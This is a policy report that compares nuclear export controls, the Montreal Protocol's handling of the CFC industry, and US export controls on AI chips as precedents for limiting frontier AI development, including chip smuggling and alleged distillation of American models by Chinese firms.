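Blackford judged in 2005 that the system still suffered from weak implementation, poor enforcement and a lack of legitimacy among states that had no say in the suppliers' rules. He proposed a binding treaty on nuclear exports, which governments have never adopted. The Arms Control Association was more positive, crediting the resolution with much of the spread of national export controls. But those laws could not catch everything. In 2013 a UN panel investigated several purchases for Iran's nuclear programme, and all of them involved at least some goods that the UN sanctions did not list.

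### Did the controls stop weapons programmes?

The controls' success is hard to measure because, as Blackford observed, refusing a licence is usually a routine decision by a middle-ranking official, while a failure makes headlines. The best evidence that they worked is that, according to McGoldrick, no member of the suppliers' group has transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology since the 1970s to a state that did not already have such plants. Iran and Libya might not have needed Khan if companies could have sold them the equipment openly.

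The black market was also a poor substitute for established suppliers. In the mid-1990s the network sent Iran 500 centrifuges, some of them retired from Pakistan's own programme. Together they could produce only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. Tradefin tried to make the strong steel rotors for Libya's centrifuges and failed. Attempts to buy restricted goods can reveal a secret programme, as Pakistan's interest in inverters did.

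But a determined government could usually find another supplier. The Arms Control Association lists ten countries that reportedly used illicit purchases to advance their nuclear programmes: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, India, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa and Syria. India, Israel and Pakistan now have nuclear weapons, and South Africa built several before dismantling them. The other six have none, but export controls are only part of the reason. Iraq's programme ended after a war and intrusive inspections, and Libya gave up its programme under diplomatic pressure after the seizure of the *BBC China*'s cargo.

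Iran's case suggests that export controls become less effective once a country has the designs and the skill to use them. Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. By 2005 Blackford thought Iran might reach industrial scale with little further outside help. In 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear installations during a 12-day war (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security*, 2026). Export controls had allowed more time for diplomacy and inspections but had not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

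### The suppliers' group in 2025 and 2026

The group still updates its lists. Its 48 governments held their annual meeting in Cape Town in July 2025 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2025) and revised the entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand, to reflect the temperatures at which they actually operate. The IAEA published that change in April 2026, together with those agreed in 2023 and 2024. Each government may apply a change when the group announces it or wait for the IAEA to publish it (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). A change agreed in 2023 could therefore take nearly three years to affect a company.

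The group has more trouble restraining its own members. Russia sold India reactor fuel in 2001 by invoking a safety exception, although India did not accept full-scope safeguards. In 2008 the United States, for strategic and commercial reasons, persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement for such safeguards. China later planned to supply more reactors to Pakistan, claiming that a 1991 agreement already covered them. McGoldrick considered that claim unfounded but noted that the group has no way to settle such disputes or to punish or expel a member.

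Members decide by consensus, so a single government can also block a new rule or a new member. India was still seeking admission in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the request, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which underlies the controls, is also under strain. Disputes stymied its review conference in New York that spring, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Researchers at SIPRI add that governments increasingly use export controls as economic weapons, which could divert money and political attention from non-proliferation.

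### Denying others and restraining oneself

Export controls limit who may receive a technology, but not how fast its owners develop it. Article III.2 of the NPT covers exports to countries without nuclear weapons, and does not prevent a company in a supplier state from designing a better centrifuge or selling more of them at home. Other parts of the treaty do include commitments to self-restraint. Most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The suppliers' guidelines do not enforce either promise on the nuclear-armed states that helped write them.

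Those states took care to protect their own programmes. In 1975 Britain wanted guidelines that would not affect its position as a nuclear-weapon state. When the group drafted the dual-use rules in the early 1990s, the British defence ministry worried that other members might apply them to Britain and make it harder to buy parts for British warheads.

Companies in supplier states keep most of their market under nuclear export controls, as chemical makers do under the inspection treaty. They lose some suspicious customers and pay for paperwork, but many of their foreign competitors must follow the same rules. The suppliers' group says its members have refused listed goods to few NPT members, and it lists "the maximum amount of legitimate nuclear and dual-use commerce" among its goals. A treaty to slow a privately driven race would have to restrict what companies do for their best customers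 and in their own laboratories. American controls on AI chips do not impose such limits, since they restrict sales to China but let American developers buy as many as they can afford.

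## The Montreal Protocol and the companies that made CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first cut and then banned the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Private companies had built the CFC business and sold mostly to other businesses, so governments could not end production by cancelling their own orders. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, resisted regulation for more than a decade before it changed its position in 1986. Every country has since joined the treaty, and legal production of CFCs has ended for all but a few exempt uses.

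### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs are cheap, stable, non-toxic and nonflammable. General Motors discovered in the 1920s that they worked well as coolants, and DuPont sold them for decades under the name Freon. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts. In 1987 American companies sold more than $500 million worth, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), and Americans owned more than $128 billion of equipment that relied on them.

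A thin layer of ozone, a form of oxygen, lies between 10 and 50 kilometres above the Earth and absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs survive long enough to drift up to this layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner layer would damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Because a tonne of CFCs does the same harm wherever a company releases it, no country could protect the ozone layer alone.

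### The American aerosol ban

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence, and it helped fund academic research into the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. But DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

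Some of DuPont's customers began giving up CFCs before the government restricted them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the federal government banned all but essential ones. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but the European Community did not, and ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept supplying aerosol makers. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that the American ban lost US producers 20 per cent of the world market. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, and CFC prices barely rose in real terms for more than a decade.

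In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses of CFCs and eventually ban them altogether. DuPont helped to organise producers and users into a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the plan. The pressure soon eased anyway, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

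DuPont then stopped funding its search for substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on this work in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price.

### DuPont's reversal

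In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported that a "hole", an area of severe ozone loss, was opening over Antarctica each spring. Models had not predicted such a large or rapid loss, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. But the image of a hole alarmed the public far more than forecasts of gradual thinning had, and environmental groups demanded immediate cuts.

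In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, studied what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Ozone fell significantly in almost every scenario they tested. They advised the company to support a limit at existing production levels, and senior managers agreed. DuPont announced its new policy that September, after the Alliance announced a similar one. DuPont also said that substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years, given the right incentives.

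DuPont's managers understood that a freeze would lead to a phase-out, even though it would have let the company keep selling as much as before. Refrigerator makers were unlikely to design new models around a coolant whose supply could not grow.

A phase-out also suited DuPont commercially. DuPont made little profit on the two main CFCs, because any large chemical company could make them and big customers demanded discounts. Producing the substitutes required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and earn higher margins. Producers expected to charge five to ten times the price of the old CFCs. Customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so only regulation could create the market. Most customers could afford the new price, because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner.

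European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but wanted one high enough to allow some growth.

### Did profit change DuPont's mind?

DuPont's executives said they had followed the science in deciding to stop making CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Within a week DuPont announced that it would end production entirely, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical because DuPont had already begun to move towards substitutes in 1986, and its vice-president for external affairs wanted to announce the phase-out before a rival took the credit.

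But profit cannot explain why DuPont changed its position when it did. Margins had been low and possible substitutes known since the late 1970s, yet DuPont spent the early 1980s resisting regulation and abandoned its research on them. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, found that the companies had stopped the work and were not hiding a substitute until the right moment. DuPont resumed its research only in 1986, when treaty negotiations were under way.

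By then the ozone hole had made strict American rules much more likely. Steed and the Alliance's director thought such rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. According to DeSombre, American producers preferred uniform international rules to tougher domestic ones that didn't apply to their foreign competitors. They had already learned from the aerosol ban what such a domestic rule could cost them.

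DuPont's commercial interests help explain why it dropped its opposition so readily and which rules it favoured. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. It accepted the treaty's 50 per cent cut as better than a faster phase-out under American law. Its support also depended on American negotiators ensuring that the treaty gave European producers no advantage. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed public pressure, scientific evidence and commercial incentives together. Their account relies partly on help from DuPont officials, who denied that expiring patents had influenced the decision.

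### Limits on production and consumption

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Industrialised countries had to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. They also had to freeze production and consumption of the three main halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

During the negotiations, the United States wanted to restrict particular uses of CFCs, starting with aerosols, while the European Community preferred to limit production capacity. The negotiators capped both production and consumption so that neither side's companies would gain an unfair advantage. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Each cap covers a group of chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, so companies could replace the easiest ones first.

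These limits bind states, and each government decides how to make companies comply. Governments have used production quotas, import licences, product bans and taxes. In 1990 the United States imposed a tax of $1.37 a pound on the most common CFCs and raised it to $5.35 by 1995. By then many ozone-depleting chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax, so some substitutes were cheaper. Some analysts think the tax contributed more to the phase-out than the treaty's limits did, but DeSombre doubts that the United States would have imposed such a tax without the treaty.

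The protocol also made it easy to tighten the limits. Members can adopt an "adjustment" by a two-thirds vote, though in practice they decide by consensus. The adjustment binds every member six months later, including any that voted against it, without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical to the treaty does require ratification.

In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the end of 1995 for industrialised countries. Dutch and American researchers, whose work the OECD report describes, estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 with no treaty and double under the original 1987 limits. Under the 1992 limits, they estimated that rates would peak at about 10 per cent above normal around 2060.

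Companies influenced how fast members could tighten the limits because they were developing the substitutes. Falkner points out that governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes, so they depended on the chemical industry to tell them what was feasible. DuPont invested both in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted to phase out some HCFCs sooner than the United States did. Falkner attributes this difference to the companies' product strategies.

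### Trade bans and the decision to join

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have benefited from the protection of the ozone layer while its factories took over the CFC business that members were giving up. Article 4 was meant to prevent this by restricting members' trade with non-members. From January 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members, and from January 1993 they had to ban exports to them. They later banned imports from non-members of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The Chemical Weapons Convention later included similar trade restrictions.

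Negotiators also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. In 1993 a panel of experts found that customs officers could not tell at a reasonable cost whether a product had been made with CFCs, and members dropped the idea. A non-member can avoid the trade bans if the members find that it fully complies with the treaty's limits, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*.

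The economist Scott Barrett argues that these measures made joining self-reinforcing. Each country that joins reduces the market open to those outside. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett explains that a treaty like this has to attract members and make them comply while still requiring deep cuts.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose ten identical countries make refrigerators, and each earns $10 million a year from sales to each of the other nine. Switching to substitutes would cost a country $45 million a year. Members of the treaty can sell to every country, but nonmembers cannot sell to members.

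| Other countries already in the treaty | Yearly profit lost by staying out | Yearly cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $45 million | Stay out |
| 4 | $40 million | $45 million | Stay out |
| 5 | $50 million | $45 million | Join |
| 9 | $90 million | $45 million | Join |

Once five countries have joined, each of the others does better by joining too. When all ten are members, a country that left would save $45 million and lose $90 million. But the first country to join pays $45 million and gains no trade advantage. This is why Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, call such a link between trade and a shared benefit, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

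A treaty of this kind therefore needs enough founding members. Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

The threat to restrict trade must also be believable, and Barrett notes that governments are often reluctant to carry out severe punishments. The treaty's members had a reason to enforce the restrictions, because doing so would keep CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett says the threat was enough, so they never had to impose them.

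South Korea is probably the best example. It was on course to produce all the CFCs it needed, and it expected switching to cost far more than it would receive in aid. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. But the OECD report says that South Korea had other reasons to join, including help with new technology, and that nobody can measure how much each one mattered.

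### Paying developing countries to comply

Trade restrictions probably worried China and India less, because both countries expected much of the growth in their CFC use to come from domestic refrigerator sales. Both said they would join only if they received enough financial help. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover China and India, and had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

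In the invented example, if a fund paid $20 million of each country's switching costs, joining would be worthwhile with three members instead of five.

The two groups of countries are equally represented on the committee that runs the fund, and a contested decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme submitted by the agencies that carry out its projects, because the plans were confusing and overlapped. Much of the fund's money pays for equipment, chemicals and advice from companies in richer countries, so DuPont and its competitors had another reason to support the treaty.

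Developing countries also had ten more years to meet the original limits. China's consumption of the main CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, while US consumption fell to almost nothing. The delay was one of the concessions made to get every country to accept the same final ban. Ratification became universal in 2009.

### Lost markets and smuggling

The substitutes business was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. DuPont spent more than $30 million on research in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner, while ICI and others raced to bring out rival products. Some customers left the market. Electronics companies started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the extra profits that producers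 made as CFCs became scarce, and limited HCFCs despite DuPont's objections.

Smaller producers, especially those in developing countries, did worse because they lacked the technology to make the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe call them the main losers from the treaty.

High taxes and the unequal deadlines also encouraged smuggling. Converting an older car's air conditioner to a new coolant cost between $200 and $800, so garages had a reason to buy illegal CFCs instead. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of goods smuggled, and the industry estimated that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use came from the black market. In 2000 DeSombre expected smuggling to fade as owners replaced their old cars, and saw a greater danger that large developing countries might refuse to give up CFCs.

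### The return of CFC-11

The most serious known violation came after the worldwide ban on CFC production took effect in 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs. These emissions should have declined steadily, but from about 2013 the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere began to fall more slowly than expected. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) explains how scientists outside China detected the excess emissions and traced much of them to the eastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

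Two monitoring networks measure CFC-11 at a total of 13 remote sites around the world. Researchers calculate global emissions from changes in these measurements and from how long the gas lasts in the atmosphere. To find where the new emissions were coming from, they measured polluted air reaching stations in South Korea and Japan and traced it back using wind records. In 2018 they reported that global emissions had increased, and in 2019 they linked the increase to eastern China.

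| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Years of higher emissions, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The uncertainty ranges show one standard deviation. Part of the uncertainty in the world totals comes from not knowing exactly how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere. An error in that figure would shift every year's total in much the same way, so the changes between years are more certain than the ranges for the totals suggest. Annual world emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes and then fell by 17,000, give or take 7,000 in each case. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Researchers have not identified the other sources because the monitoring networks do not cover enough of the world.

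The increase probably came from companies secretly making new CFC-11, most likely for insulating foam, and not from old equipment. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, also rose and fell in eastern China.

The Chinese government inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. Its inspectors found much less illegal production than the air measurements implied. Emissions were back to their earlier level by 2019, before the pandemic slowed the economy. The inspections may not explain the whole decline, because production seems to have started falling in 2017 or 2018.

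When a country violates the treaty, the treaty's response focuses on helping it return to compliance and reserves penalties for extreme cases (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, 2023). Foreign scientists could expose the violation in China, but only Chinese officials had the power to enter the factories and shut them down.

NOAA expects limited damage to the ozone layer if emissions stay down. But the illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in products, mainly foam, and that CFC-11 will leak out over many years.

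### Ozone recovery

The ozone layer is slowly recovering. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was about 30 per cent smaller than the largest on record, in 2006, according to NASA. A single year is weak evidence, because weather affects the size of the hole. The fall in ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere, by about 15 per cent between 1994 and 2021, is a better sign. According to a 2022 assessment reported by AGCanada, ozone should return to its 1980 level by 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

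The Montreal Protocol's production caps leave out feedstocks, chemicals that companies use up in making other products. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that factories are releasing more of them than expected. Feedstock emissions and space debris could set the ozone layer's recovery back by up to a decade, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

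Such problems may also become harder to detect. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

HFCs, which the industry adopted in place of older chemicals, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and their use grew rapidly. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to reduce HFCs. The International Ozone Commission cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Companies that had replaced CFCs with HCFCs and then HFCs had to change products again.

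### How well the comparison with AI holds

Barrett described the starting conditions for the Montreal Protocol as "unusually favourable". The health benefits were large, the costs were modest, and the companies that made the harmful product were also the best placed to sell its replacement. A treaty that limited frontier AI would offer developers no comparable new market, because they already sell the older or more specialised models that customers could use instead.

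CFCs were also a mature product. Companies had been making them for half a century, and by the mid-1980s producers expected growth of only several per cent a year. The treaty set off a race to develop substitutes, and it did not have to stop anyone from inventing something. Limits on frontier AI, by contrast, would have to stop companies from building products they expect to be far more valuable than those they sell today.

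The CFC business was also far smaller. Adjusted for inflation, American companies' CFC sales in 1987 were well under 1 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

In other ways the two industries are more alike. Fewer than half a dozen major producers dominated the CFC business, and a handful of companies lead in frontier AI. Trade measures could also work for AI if the agreement's members controlled most of the market for AI services or the supply of chips. But these measures would put less pressure on a country with a large home market and its own suppliers, as China's and India's demands for money under the Protocol suggest. Secret AI training would also be harder to detect than secret CFC production, because it leaves nothing in the atmosphere for foreign scientists to measure.

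The American aerosol ban is a more hopeful precedent because, by regulating first, the United States gave its own companies a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. A strict national AI law might have a similar effect. But the ban came nine years before the treaty, and DuPont spent most of that time fighting further regulation at home. It began to support international limits only when the ozone hole made stricter American rules look inevitable.

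## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run frontier AI models. No treaty requires these controls; the United States imposed them under its own law, and the Netherlands and Japan use their own laws to control some of the machines that make such chips. Although private companies finance AI development, the controls affect it because those companies depend on very few suppliers. But the American government aims to stay ahead of China, and the controls do not slow American developers.

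### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers and packages the processors with fast memory from South Korean and American suppliers. To print the finest circuits, it uses extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which project patterns with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and it gets their light sources from a subsidiary in California. Other firms build the chips into servers. Many of the servers go to cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which use some of the computing power themselves and rent out the rest.

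A government with authority over Nvidia, TSMC or ASML can affect nearly every frontier developer, and a rival supplier would take years to catch up. Control is weaker further along the supply chain because many distributors, server makers and data centres handle the finished chips, and customers who rent computing power never take delivery of the chips they use.

American law applies to TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, which treats some goods made abroad as American exports if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that grants export licences, extended this approach to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

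### The arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan

The US rules of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers would have lost Chinese customers to foreign competitors if other governments had not imposed similar controls. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to align their controls, but they have never published a text.

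Each government then acted under its own law. In July 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September, the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, a type that Nikon of Japan also makes. The Netherlands had kept ASML's newer extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Neither country's 2023 rules name China.

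Governments usually coordinate controls on dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. Three supplier governments avoided that problem by reaching a private understanding. It is looser than the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, which have a published text and a system for reporting refused licences. No public commitment prevents any of the three governments from relaxing its rules.

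### Thresholds and redesigned chips

The American rules rely on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

In 2022 the United States generally required a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance was at least 4,800 and it had very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia continued selling to China by offering chips with slower connections. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on one of these, the H800. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) tightened the rules from that November to make it harder for China to modernise its military. The new thresholds no longer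 depended on connection speed, so Nvidia designed a chip with much less processing power.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | How it differed | Treatment for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Original design | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | A100 with slower connections | Restricted in 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | H100 with slower connections | Restricted in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Far less processing power, but fast memory | Restricted in April 2025, then allowed under licence |
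| H200 | 15,800 | Original design | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on H20 inventory and purchase commitments when the Trump administration restricted exports of the chip. The administration reversed its decision in July 2025, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those exports.

A broader plan, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), never took effect. Issued in the last days of the Biden administration, it would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers that a developer obtains by training. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the plan.

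### Legal sales on new terms

President Trump announced in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) told officials to consider each application to export an advanced chip to China on its merits, rather than presume refusal, if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and met a limit on memory speed. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order, and that total shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of those to American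 customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. The buyer had to screen its own customers, and the application had to list any remote users in China and several other countries.

The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Deliveries then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of these chips and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

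Beijing had become the main obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in China. It had restricted imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were held in Hong Kong pending its approval. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why.

### The rule on rented computing

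Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closed this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between them. Data centres that already serve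 such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers diversion a risk there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Finally, the rule repeals most of the 2025 plan, including the control on model weights, so no specific export control now covers the models that American companies train.

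Companies reacted within weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that the rule delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them in foreign data centres.

### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

Each wilful violation of American export law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction without a criminal trial. These penalties apply to established companies as well as smugglers. In 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

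In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a small Houston company, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The company and its owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The department announced the cases on the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

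SemiAnalysis gives a far higher total, estimating that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That would mean between half a million and a million, depending on the chip model. The Houston case probably involved several thousand.

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were taking its chips to China. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, by then reinstated as chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed they were. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang still maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) was more narrow, saying he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would divert them.

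Much of the questioning of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in the Senate concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation for diverting chips to China and denies wrongdoing. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned of the investigation in 2024, but Nvidia did not stop selling to Megaspeed until June 2025. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres, and Huang said it got the impression that the company did not want it to look at some of the boxes. Nvidia could refuse further sales, but it had no legal power to open the boxes and would lose revenue if it found a violation.

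Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created a board committee on export controls and developed Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps locate its chips. Such a system could be more reliable than end-user certificates, but it would have to work even when the chips' owner tries to defeat it.

### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the United States has obtained 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US share was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker models. Epoch relies mainly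 on customs records, which can miss chips smuggled in through other countries.

In September 2026, the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan gave a higher estimate, saying that China has 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu seems to have been counting computing in general, and even on his figures the United States has more than twice China's capacity.

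The gap between the largest sites is wider still. Huawei has built a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that it has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its hardware is. Epoch estimated at the start of 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Smuggled chips, rented chips and more efficient training methods partly explain how the models have stayed this close despite the weaker hardware. American officials emphasise another explanation, that Chinese companies learn from American models.

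### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American developers also use the technique, often to make smaller versions of their own models.

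China-based AI companies had made millions of requests to American AI models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allegedly used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get round American companies' ban on users in China. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and substantially shortens development.

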